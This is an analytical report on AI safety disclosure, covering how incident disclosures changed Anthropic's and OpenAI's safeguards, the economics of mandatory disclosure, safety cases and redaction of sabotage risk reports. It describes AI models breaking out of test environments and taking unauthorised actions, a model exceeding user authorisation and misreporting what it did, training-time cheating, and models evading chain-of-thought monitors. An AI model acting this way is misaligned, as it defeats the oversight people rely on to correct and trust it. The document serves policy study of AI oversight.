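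This is the best evidence that a disclosure changed what an AI developer did, because Anthropic itself says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation, and the two-day gap is consistent with that. OpenAI's account described a specific kind of failure that Anthropic could look for in an area where it had been reviewing only a sample of transcripts after the fact.

A month later, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company described its new safeguards:

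- a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person;
- a similar classifier for the riskier forms of reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had paused for several weeks;
- stronger isolation for its most dangerous internal cybersecurity tests;
- wider monitoring, after the fact, of most other ways in which its staff use frontier agents;
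- conditions for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, including live monitoring.

Anthropic had already taken these steps when the 31 August announcement reported them, so that announcement did not cause them. Its public admission on 30 July might have, since it exposed the company to questions from Congress and others about what it would do next. The UK AI Security Institute's report on 4 August that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in the Institute's own tests might also have prompted them. More likely, the incidents alone were enough, because they showed Anthropic that it was relying on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment, and that this layer had failed.

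Several other measures in the same announcement predate the incidents and the summer's publicity, and none followed a public disclosure. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after finding signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of those in use as faulty. Also in April it began a company-wide security drive and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It said it did this because the risks from its models and its own use of agents were growing faster than its defences were improving. In the security drive, Anthropic overlooked the evaluations run by third parties, where the three break-ins took place.

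In a September follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had not indicated misbehaviour this severe, and said it had since added tests for such behaviour. The incidents therefore changed the company's evidence as well as its safeguards. A safety case for the same models that relied on the older tests would have seemed stronger than it was.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

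On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had cancelled the October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra, after internal tests found that the model fell short of the company's standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and did not always tell them accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which two, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

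On this account, an internal test led to the decision, and the company made its disclosure afterwards, to a newspaper and in a form it chose. The prospect of disclosure could still have mattered, because under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, releasing Astra would have meant publishing at least some poor results alongside its predecessor's better ones, a few weeks after the pause in training. No evidence shows that this influenced the decision, and customers would soon have noticed the faults anyway.

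OpenAI did not release GPT‑6.1 Astra, so it never had to publish a transparency report for the model. The public therefore knows less about the tests that stopped the release than it would if the model had passed them.

| Decision | What outsiders had learned beforehand | What they learned afterwards | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes its models resist jailbreaks, 2025 | The scaling policy | A public report on the safeguards | Public commitment |
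| Anthropic repairs and redesigns its classifiers, by September 2025 | Government testers had the design and known weaknesses, in confidence | A public summary | Outside test, which confidential disclosure improved |
| Anthropic patches its internal monitoring, 2026 | METR's tester had internal access | Findings published in May | Outside test |
| OpenAI extends its monitoring, summer 2026 | The public knew of the attack from July | A technical report on 26 August | Incident, perhaps with publicity |
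| Anthropic searches its evaluation records, July 2026 | OpenAI's announcement two days earlier | Three incidents, reported on 30 July | Another company's disclosure |
| Anthropic adds live classifiers and wider monitoring, August 2026 | The three incidents | A public post on 31 August | Incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT‑6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Nothing about the failed tests | An interview, without the names of two evaluations | Internal test |

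### Openness across the industry

These cases come from two of the companies that disclose the most. The rest of the industry has disclosed little, and some companies now disclose less than they did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

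Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Its researchers revised the indicators and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The added companies do not explain the whole fall. The 13 companies averaged 40, for a total of about 520, and two of the new ones, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Even if the other two had scored zero, the remaining nine would have averaged about 55. The new indicators might explain the rest, but disclosure did get worse in some cases. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

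The index provides little direct information about safeguards. Companies earn points for disclosing information on subjects such as training data, computing power and environmental impact, and a company could disclose all of this without running any monitoring tool. Anthropic was making its classifiers harder to defeat in the same year that average transparency fell, so transparency and safeguards don't always change in the same direction.

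A second index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (winter edition, 2025), grades safety as well as openness. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. Grades for information sharing ranged from A− for Anthropic to D− for Meta. No company scored above a D in the category that includes internal monitoring and control of models, and Anthropic got a D. Openness had evidently not produced safeguards that satisfied the reviewers. However, the grades cannot settle whether disclosure improves safeguards, because reviewers can give credit only for safeguards they know about. A secretive company with an excellent monitoring tool would do badly in both categories.

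The summer 2026 edition, still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's website in early December, covers nine companies. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. xAI had answered the previous one. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F, while the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

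According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the evaluators also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, which the evaluators called "moving the goalposts". California's disclosure law had been in force for six months by then, but it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they do so openly. Karnofsky would reply that some of the old commitments should have been dropped, and a grade can't show whether a company dropped a useful promise or an unworkable one.

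### How much credit disclosure deserves

There is no strong evidence that any legal duty to disclose led to these safeguards. Anthropic showed its classifiers and monitoring to testers voluntarily. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack after the victim had already made it public, and it is doubtful that any American state law required a report. The Next Web adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack. Legal duties may have had effects that leave no trace, such as a company improving a monitoring tool before writing its first report under SB 53. But if those effects were large, it is a little surprising that the two best-documented companies both monitored their evaluations poorly until the summer of 2026.

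Disclosure itself was mostly responsible for Anthropic's search in July and partly responsible for the repairs that followed. It made the government testers more effective and gave Anthropic's staff a reason to hesitate before weakening the classifiers. How much it contributed to OpenAI's monitoring is unknown, and there is no evidence that it affected the decision on GPT‑6.1 Astra.

In the July case, Anthropic acted because OpenAI publicly described the kind of failure within a day or so of discovering it. If OpenAI had reported the attack only to California's emergency office, whose first annual report is not due until January 2027, Anthropic might have waited more than five months for a hint that it should check its own evaluations.

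## Does a duty to disclose discourage developers from looking for problems?

Anthropic found the three break-ins by its models because it went looking for them. A company that must disclose whatever it finds has a reason not to look. Economists have modelled this problem since the 1980s, and in their models a duty to disclose reduces testing under some rules and makes no difference under others. Several writers have raised this worry about AI, but there appears to be no documented case of a developer choosing not to use a monitoring tool so that it wouldn't have to disclose what the tool found.

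### When ignorance pays

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied a seller that can test its product at no cost. They found that, paradoxically, the seller will test and disclose the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory.

Suppose customers think a monitoring tool could catch anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of staged attacks, with an average of 70 percent. If disclosure is voluntary, customers take silence as a sign of a bad result, as in unravelling, so the developer tests its tool and publishes the result. If the law requires developers to publish any result they have, customers can infer that a silent developer that obeys the law hasn't tested its tool, so they assume 70 percent. A developer that prefers a certain 70 percent to a gamble between 50 and 90 percent therefore leaves its tool untested.

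Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that makes a product more valuable from foreknowledge that only changes who gains from the sale. A seller that can hide bad results will pay for too many tests, because it can publish the good results and withhold the rest. Shavell concluded that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Buyers are different because a mining company, for example, would be unlikely to pay for a survey of a field if it had to tell the owner about the gold before making an offer.

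The model in Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) is closer to the problem of safeguards. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will cause on average. Customers bear the harm and can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has learned anything.

With a straight-line demand curve, profit in this model is proportional to (a − h)², where h is the expected harm per customer and a is the most that any customer would pay for a harmless product, minus the cost of making it. As an invented example, let a be 10, let h be 2 or 6 with equal probability, and suppose half of all developers have tested. Under voluntary disclosure, developers stay silent if they never tested or if they found a harm of 6. Customers therefore expect a harm of 4.67 from a silent developer, compared with an average of 4 across all developers.

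| Developer's profit | Voluntary disclosure | Mandatory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| It tests and finds low harm | 64 | 64 |
| It tests and finds high harm | 28.4 (it stays silent) | 16 |
| It does not test | 28.4 | 36 |
| Average if it tests, before the cost of the test | 46.2 | 40 |
| Gain from testing | 17.8 | 4 |

A test that costs 10 is therefore worth running only if there is no duty to disclose. The duty increases the developer's loss from a bad result, because the developer has to publish it. It also makes not testing less damaging, because customers stop suspecting an untested developer of hiding something.

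Under the duty, customers see every test result, but developers run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple rule for telling which. In the straight-line case, information under a disclosure duty is worth twice as much to society as to the firm, so the developer in the example would skip any test costing between 4 and 8, even though society would gain from it.

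### When the duty does less damage

The disincentive disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so bad news doesn't deter them. The firm still wants to know the risk to set its price. Under negligence, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the disincentive returns because firms take just enough care to avoid paying.

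Strict liability would help less with AI catastrophes than with smaller harms, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. A developer can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, and many victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from it.

Polinsky and Shavell also leave out repair, the best reason to look for a fault. Firms in their model choose how careful to be before they learn the risk. But if a monitoring tool catches the coding agent using a password from a stray file, engineers can change the password the same day. The more a developer gains from such repairs, the less a disclosure duty will deter it from monitoring.

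In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) take into account repairs and sellers who already suspect a problem. In their example, a homeowner has lived in a house for ten years and thinks there may be water under the foundations. She can hire a surveyor, but would have to show the report to any buyer. Owners of better houses hire surveyors even when they don't have to, so that buyers won't confuse them with owners of worse ones. Owners with the strongest suspicions don't hire one, and hope buyers will assume their houses are average.

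If AI developers behave like these homeowners, a disclosure duty will discourage monitoring most at the companies whose agents most need it. The duty may still be worth keeping. In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, mandatory disclosure does better than voluntary disclosure because a seller who is allowed to hide bad news never passes it on to the buyer who could act on it. Voluntary disclosure can do better if the extra investigation it encourages leads sellers to make more repairs before the sale.

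### How the coding agent's developer could avoid knowing

The developer of the coding agent has subtler options than going without a monitoring tool. It could monitor only a sample of sessions, delete the logs after a week, or raise the score at which the tool alerts a person. If the higher score cut false alarms from 500 to 100 a month and the detection rate from 90 to 60 percent, it would save 200 hours of staff time a month, at half an hour per alarm. That is a legitimate reason to raise the score, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company wanted to save time or to detect fewer problems.

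Each of these choices would also leave the developer with fewer incidents to report, because it can't report what it has no reason to suspect.

In the economists' models, customers notice when a firm is silent. But when a developer deploys an agent internally, outsiders may not know that the agent exists, let alone whether anyone monitors it. The developer therefore loses little by not looking for problems, whether or not it has a duty to disclose them, and the duty mainly makes finding a problem worse for the developer.

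Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, warn that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. Ryan Greenblatt describes another version of the problem in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He would like an independent team inside each company to have the same access as employees and write about the company's risks. But staff might then share less with one another, because anything the team heard could end up in its report. Greenblatt calls this the company "burying its head in the sand". Fewer of the people who could act on the information would have it.

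Neither source gives an example of a developer that avoided looking for problems because it would have to disclose them. Anthropic and OpenAI both extended their monitoring in 2026, while California's disclosure law was in force, so the law did not stop them from doing so. But both had just had serious incidents, which gave them an unusually strong reason to look. Their behaviour is also weak evidence about companies that publish less and attract less attention.

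### Risk reports or safety cases?

Greenblatt also thinks that the wrong kind of document can discourage people from looking for problems. He wants developers to publish risk reports instead of concentrating on safety cases. His risk report would cover whether the company had kept its safety commitments, what incidents had occurred, what relevant employees said in interviews, and where the evidence was too weak to rule out a risk. It would not have to state how large the overall risk was.

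His main objection to safety cases is that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will start to think like advocates. They would also be under pressure to make a weak case look strong, because the company would very likely go ahead without a good one. He does not expect companies to write safety cases that deal seriously with the risks that worry him most. He concedes that people writing a risk report could also face pressure to play down their concerns, but thinks it helps if their stated task is to present the strongest arguments on both sides.

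Redwood Research's post has a good reply to this concern: developers should bear the burden of proof, and a risk report seems to remove it. Evidence of danger will be scarce, and companies can hide it or avoid collecting it. A public conclusion that a company cannot show its model is safe sounds like a reason to pause, while a conclusion that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger sounds like permission to continue.

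Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof, and thinks people should object when a developer of highly capable models cannot meet it. But he expects companies to respond with bad safety cases, and doubts that the criticism "the safety case was poorly done" would lead anyone to take strong action. He also expects employees to look for evidence of risk less often if their company concentrates on safety cases. As a compromise, he proposes that developers attempt a safety case, include it in the risk report for others to criticise, and say so when they can no longer make a convincing one.

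The reply is stronger than Greenblatt allows in one respect, because a safety case makes missing evidence easier to see. If the developer of the coding agent never measures its monitoring tool's detection rate, the safety case will lack evidence for a sub-claim. A risk report could omit the number without an obvious gap, unless someone made the company list what it doesn't know. But the missing evidence matters only if a reader can reject the safety case, and no American state law gives an official that power before release. Under those laws, readers would probably learn more from Greenblatt's list of unknowns than from a safety case that nobody could reject.

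### The Nimrod aircraft and Leveson's criticism

The best-known failure of a safety case supports Greenblatt's suspicion of advocates. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had declared the aircraft safe the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent Nimrod Review, which reported in October 2009.

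The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years to write and cost more than £400,000, according to review passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors and missing the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption undermined the whole exercise.

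In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults in the military's safety cases. The documents were long and obscure, the ministry routinely outsourced them, and the people who operated the equipment contributed too little. Audits covered only the process. An auditor who checks whether an AI developer followed its own framework, as in Illinois, could make the same mistake.

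A burden of proof did not prevent the loss of the Nimrod. The Ministry of Defence could have rejected the safety case but accepted it. The review also found that the contractor had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open", meaning that it had not finished dealing with them, and had not told the ministry how many there were. The contractor therefore had a list of what remained unexamined, much like the one that Greenblatt wants. A risk report might have revealed the length of that list to the ministry if the report's reviewers had insisted on seeing it.

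Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but changing how people used them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", making them shorter, and doing more of the work in-house. In another speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. Feakins and colleagues point out that the new name did not last, since the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

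Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticized safety cases more broadly in a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is, and that they should try to show it is unsafe instead. Her argument is close to Greenblatt's objection, but it draws on decades of work on accidents. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the result as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little of it making the system safe.

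Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". The paper appeared soon after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when Americans were debating whether to require safety cases offshore. Some readers thought the claim seriously weakened the argument for requiring them. Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic Group disagreed with those readers in a review of the paper.

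The comparison is weak. Offshore drilling is dangerous with or without safety cases, and Britain introduced them offshore after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Deepwater Horizon was drilling in American waters, where regulators did not require a safety case. A fairer test would compare similar rigs under different rules, or the same rigs before and after the rules changed.

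Defenders of safety cases don't have that evidence either. Sujan and colleagues (2016) describe safety cases as an accepted way in several industries to show that a company manages risk in a disciplined way, but they also cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. Leveson's advice to look for ways a system is unsafe does not depend on the accident rates, and a developer could follow it whichever document it had to write.

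### Making companies look

A regulator could counter the incentive not to look for problems by ordering developers to test and monitor, or by having reviewers ask what they failed to examine. It could also make disclosure less damaging to developers by keeping their reports confidential or protecting companies that report their own faults.

#### A duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose everything they find, because no firm could avoid a bad result by not testing. But regulators know too little to specify all the right tests. American rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. They also require mattresses to resist a flame for 30 minutes, but don't require anyone to test how poisonous the smoke is.

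A rule for the coding agent might require the developer to monitor every internal session and stage 200 attacks of ten specified kinds. The developer would have to find out how its tool handled those ten kinds. It would have no more reason than before to try an eleventh kind, and might have less, because it could say that it had passed the official test.

The Massachusetts water suppliers had to sample their water, so the state learned of violations the suppliers might have preferred to miss, even though some suppliers gamed the sampling. Similarly, a rule requiring developers to monitor a minimum share of sessions would be harder to evade than a duty to disclose whatever they happen to discover.

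#### Confidential reports

American aviation introduced confidential reporting after a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

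The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. NASA took over handling the reports the next year because pilots were more likely to confide in an agency that could not punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

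Pilots and other aviation staff have sent in a very large number of reports, so the scheme clearly gets people to disclose problems. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish. American flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. The reports are also voluntary, so nobody can use them to calculate how often a problem occurs.

An AI version of the aviation reporting scheme could let an engineer report that colleagues had ignored an alert about the coding agent, and let other developers learn of the fault without being told which company had it. This would speed up the kind of warning Anthropic got from OpenAI in July. But the aviation scheme mainly protects individuals. A company deciding whether to buy a monitoring tool has more to lose than a pilot whose licence is at risk, and because there are so few frontier developers,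 others could often guess which one had the fault.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers of whole companies agree to keep their findings private, which may make developers less averse to scrutiny and more open with them. But they admit that this limits only public embarrassment, because a regulator who reads the findings can still decide that the company's practices are inadequate. There is no direct evidence yet that confidentiality leads AI developers to look harder for faults. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring at least shows that a company will let an outsider search for weaknesses when it has some control over what becomes public.

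#### Protection for companies that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a more direct bargain since 1995. If a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. The company still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rule.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves under this policy later complied better with the rules and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also scrutinized these companies less, which seems to have been justified. The result is encouraging, but the companies chose to come forward, so they may have been the ones already trying to improve.

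The EPA's policy excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring. If a legislature required AI developers to use monitoring tools and copied this exclusion, the tools' findings would get no protection, and developers would have a reason to keep the tools as insensitive as the rules allowed. Lawmakers who want both compulsory monitoring and protection for findings would need to protect what the required tools find as well, perhaps on condition that the developer fixes the fault by a deadline.

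If reporting an incident protected developers from every consequence, they could skip a safeguard, wait for something to go wrong and then report it. The EPA's approach partly avoids this problem by denying protection for repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm.

#### Asking what nobody examined

A reviewer who asks only for results learns nothing about the tests a developer chose not to run. *Test Design*, a paper on how sellers choose tests, gives the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. If the journal responds well, the student tells employers. If it rejects the paper, the student can say nothing, and employers can't tell that the student submitted it. Similarly, a developer could commission three tests of its monitoring tool and mention only the best one.

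Most readers won't infer that undisclosed information is unfavourable. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Recipients were not suspicious enough when information was withheld, as the title of Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* indicates.

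The questions a reviewer asks can affect whether developers look for problems. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a buyer who asks whether the seller investigated and got bad news. If the seller has to answer truthfully, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory disclosure, and the seller has the same reason not to investigate. Asking what the developer left unexamined has a different effect, because a developer that hasn't looked has to give an embarrassing answer.

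Some of the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues consider most urgent are of this kind. A developer would report which worrying behaviours it monitors and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would not have to list the defects it found, which Charnock and colleagues think might be better suited to private reports.

Reviewers can find gaps in monitoring, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, but a private reviewer can't force a company to answer questions. Polinsky and Shavell assume that an outside auditor cannot establish whether a firm has information it denies having, whereas a state can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Greenblatt's reviewers would have the weaker power of stating publicly whether they had received enough information to judge the risk.

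For the coding agent, a reviewer could ask which sessions ran without the monitoring tool, which kinds of attack the red team never staged, how long the company keeps its logs, and who raised the score needed for an alert. If the company raised that score to save 200 hours a month, it could show the calculation. The reviewer could then ask whether anyone had checked how many more attacks the tool would miss.

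## What do readers of the unredacted version learn that the public does not?

AI developers redact parts of their safety documents to protect trade secrets, to avoid helping people misuse a model, and to keep the details of safeguards from anyone who might evade them. METR has read the unredacted versions of two Anthropic reports on sabotage by AI models, and it mostly agreed with the redactions. It learned more by asking questions, and some of the answers showed that a published claim was incomplete or probably wrong. Nobody could have guessed this from the redacted passages.

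### Reasons for withholding text

Anthropic (2025) said that the public version of its first sabotage report omits text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It used almost the same wording in a later report under the third version of its scaling policy. Redacting text on commercial grounds depends on a judgement about public benefit, which the company makes itself before asking reviewers to comment.

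According to Charnock and colleagues, a disclosure about internal deployment could, for example, reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model's release, or show them which steps of the training process a developer has handed over to its own models. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel compelled to do the same. Some of these secrets lose their value quickly, so Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

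Published details of monitoring tools may also reach the models being monitored. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic omitted specific weaknesses in its monitoring from the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

### Alignment practices and safeguards

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch specific violations by hostile users or misaligned models. A developer can usually describe an alignment practice openly, such as training a model to follow a written set of principles, because the description doesn't reveal a particular weakness. Details of a classifier or an internal monitoring setup could reveal one. For these, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public a redacted or general account and giving trusted outsiders the full documents over encrypted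 channels like those auditors already use.

The developer of the coding agent could therefore publish the principles it trained the agent to follow, including a rule against using passwords that nobody gave the agent. It would withhold the list of attacks that the monitoring tool missed.

But the distinction only identifies what a developer can publish without weakening its security. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which often apply to training. In Anthropic's first sabotage report, the redacted passages included details of how the company trains its models and filters their training data. From the security argument alone, a reader would have expected the company to be more open about training than about monitoring.

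Training can also determine whether a monitoring tool works. Many of these tools check a model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model during training for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. To judge how far to trust such a tool, outsiders also need to know how the model was trained.

### Can a monitoring tool survive disclosure?

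In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system, as long as the key stayed secret. Security engineers still follow this principle, partly because secrets leak and partly because outsiders who can examine a design find faults that its designers missed. By this standard, a monitoring tool is poorly designed if it works only while nobody understands it.

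The principle doesn't fit monitoring tools very well, because most of them have nothing like a key, which is short, random and quick to replace. A monitoring tool built on an AI model has weaknesses that even its developer can't list, and fixing one may leave many similar ones. Someone with a copy of the tool could try attacks on it in private until one succeeded.

Some kinds of monitoring do come close to Kerckhoffs's ideal. Suppose staff read a random 10 percent of the coding agent's sessions in full. The company could safely publish that figure, because the agent still wouldn't know which sessions staff would choose, and that random choice serves as the key. If the agent needed 20 sessions to complete an act of sabotage, staff would have an 88 percent chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

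METR (2026) reports that its researcher, attacking Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. It adds that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. So monitoring that covers an agent's planning as well as its actions should depend less on secrecy, at least while agents have to plan in writing.

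A model can also learn to evade a monitoring tool whose details were never published. If the model loses points during reinforcement learning whenever the tool flags its behavior, it may learn to avoid being flagged instead of behaving better. When Anthropic built a classifier for its riskier training environments in the summer of 2026, it modified the design to avoid giving the model this incentive.

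For now, developers have good reason to hide the known weaknesses of a monitoring tool, especially those they haven't fixed. They have much less reason to hide how much of their AI use the tool covers, how often it catches staged attacks or how quickly staff respond. They should also disclose when a safety case depends on secrecy. The coding agent's developer could test its tool twice, once with attackers who know nothing about it and once with attackers who have read its design. If the detection rate fell from 90 to 55 percent, publishing both numbers would show how much of the protection came from secrecy without revealing how to get past the tool.

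### Four tests for a redaction

When Anthropic gave METR its first sabotage report, it asked for a public opinion on the planned redactions. METR judged them by four tests, which it used again in 2026:

- **Scope:** how much text did the developer remove, and what kind?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reason that the developer gives in public?
- **Balance:** does the redaction strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
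- **Materiality:** does the hidden text matter to any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

Suppose the coding agent's developer blacks out two short passages, the list of missed attacks and the 90 percent detection rate, and gives "security" as the reason for both. Hiding the list for that reason is a fair compromise, but hiding the rate is not, because the rate would hardly help an attacker. If the reviewer also thinks that 90 percent is too low for the access the agent has, the rate is material. The reviewer could then tell the public, without revealing the number, that one redaction conceals a figure that poses no security risk and that the company and the reviewer disagree about whether it is good enough.

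No state law provides a check like this until Illinois begins its audits. But the four tests cover only passages that a developer wrote and then removed, not anything it never wrote down.

### The pilot review of 2025

In its first sabotage report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company produced the report voluntarily and called it practice for obligations it might later have under its own scaling policy.

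METR began work on 20 August 2025, when it received a draft with the proposed redactions and replacement text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October, agreed that the risk was very low and found the redactions justified on balance. The redactions were fairly small, and METR confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred, so that readers could be more confident that nothing else had been removed.

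Some of the hidden text mattered to METR's review, including Anthropic's estimate of the increase in "effective compute" behind Opus 4. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and the estimate helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability since an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Other hidden details helped METR accept that the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the specifics but recommended that it summarise them. In the final public version, Anthropic acknowledged that it had shared the estimate and some details of the difference between the two models.

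The materiality test, applied strictly, would have missed these passages, because it covers only hidden text that matters to the reviewer's disagreements, and these passages gave the reviewer a reason to agree. Public readers also need to know when hidden text supports a reviewer's approval, because otherwise they can't tell how much of that approval rests on evidence they haven't seen.

The most important discovery was that Anthropic's training might have put more than negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic had received a checklist of assumptions on which METR's assessment depended, including that the company had not penalised the model for writing about scheming or deception in its chain of thought. Anthropic first replied that the pressure from training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might be wrong, and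 revised parts of the report.

Nobody had redacted this fact. The company had apparently got it wrong, and might not have found out if an outsider hadn't asked. The error affected one of METR's main disagreements with the report, that Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without any sign in its written reasoning. Anthropic later described publicly, in another model's system card, how it had dealt with such pressure in several models.

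METR could check Anthropic's answers only to a limited extent. It could not directly verify the estimates of effective compute. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's replies to the checklist, to see whether their accounts matched, but managed only one interview before it finished the review. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. For many other claims, METR had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it thought its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

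### Five redactions and two dozen questions

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a second sabotage report, this time on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received a draft on 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and reviewed both. METR (2026) recommends reading the February review, because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

The public version had five redactions, each with a footnote giving Anthropic's reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists four for "intellectual property protection" and one for "public safety reasons". METR largely accepted these labels, but it found that one of the first four passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property, and it would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth.

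METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The passages did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft. Some requests led to several rounds of messages.

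Anthropic scanned its reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with a scoring system, for tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the information about this scan a significant issue, its term for a problem that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. After Anthropic shared more about the results, the human review and some additional scans, METR downgraded the issue to minor.

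The same correspondence showed that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of the environments. This made METR less certain, but much of the doubt was removed by a basic check Anthropic had people do, which found that the unscanned environments didn't look more worrying than the rest. If the coding agent's monitoring tool failed at the same rate, 2,000 of its 50,000 monthly sessions would go unmonitored. That might be harmless if the failures were random, but not if they happened mostly in the longest or strangest sessions. Only a reader who knew about the failures could ask whether they were random.

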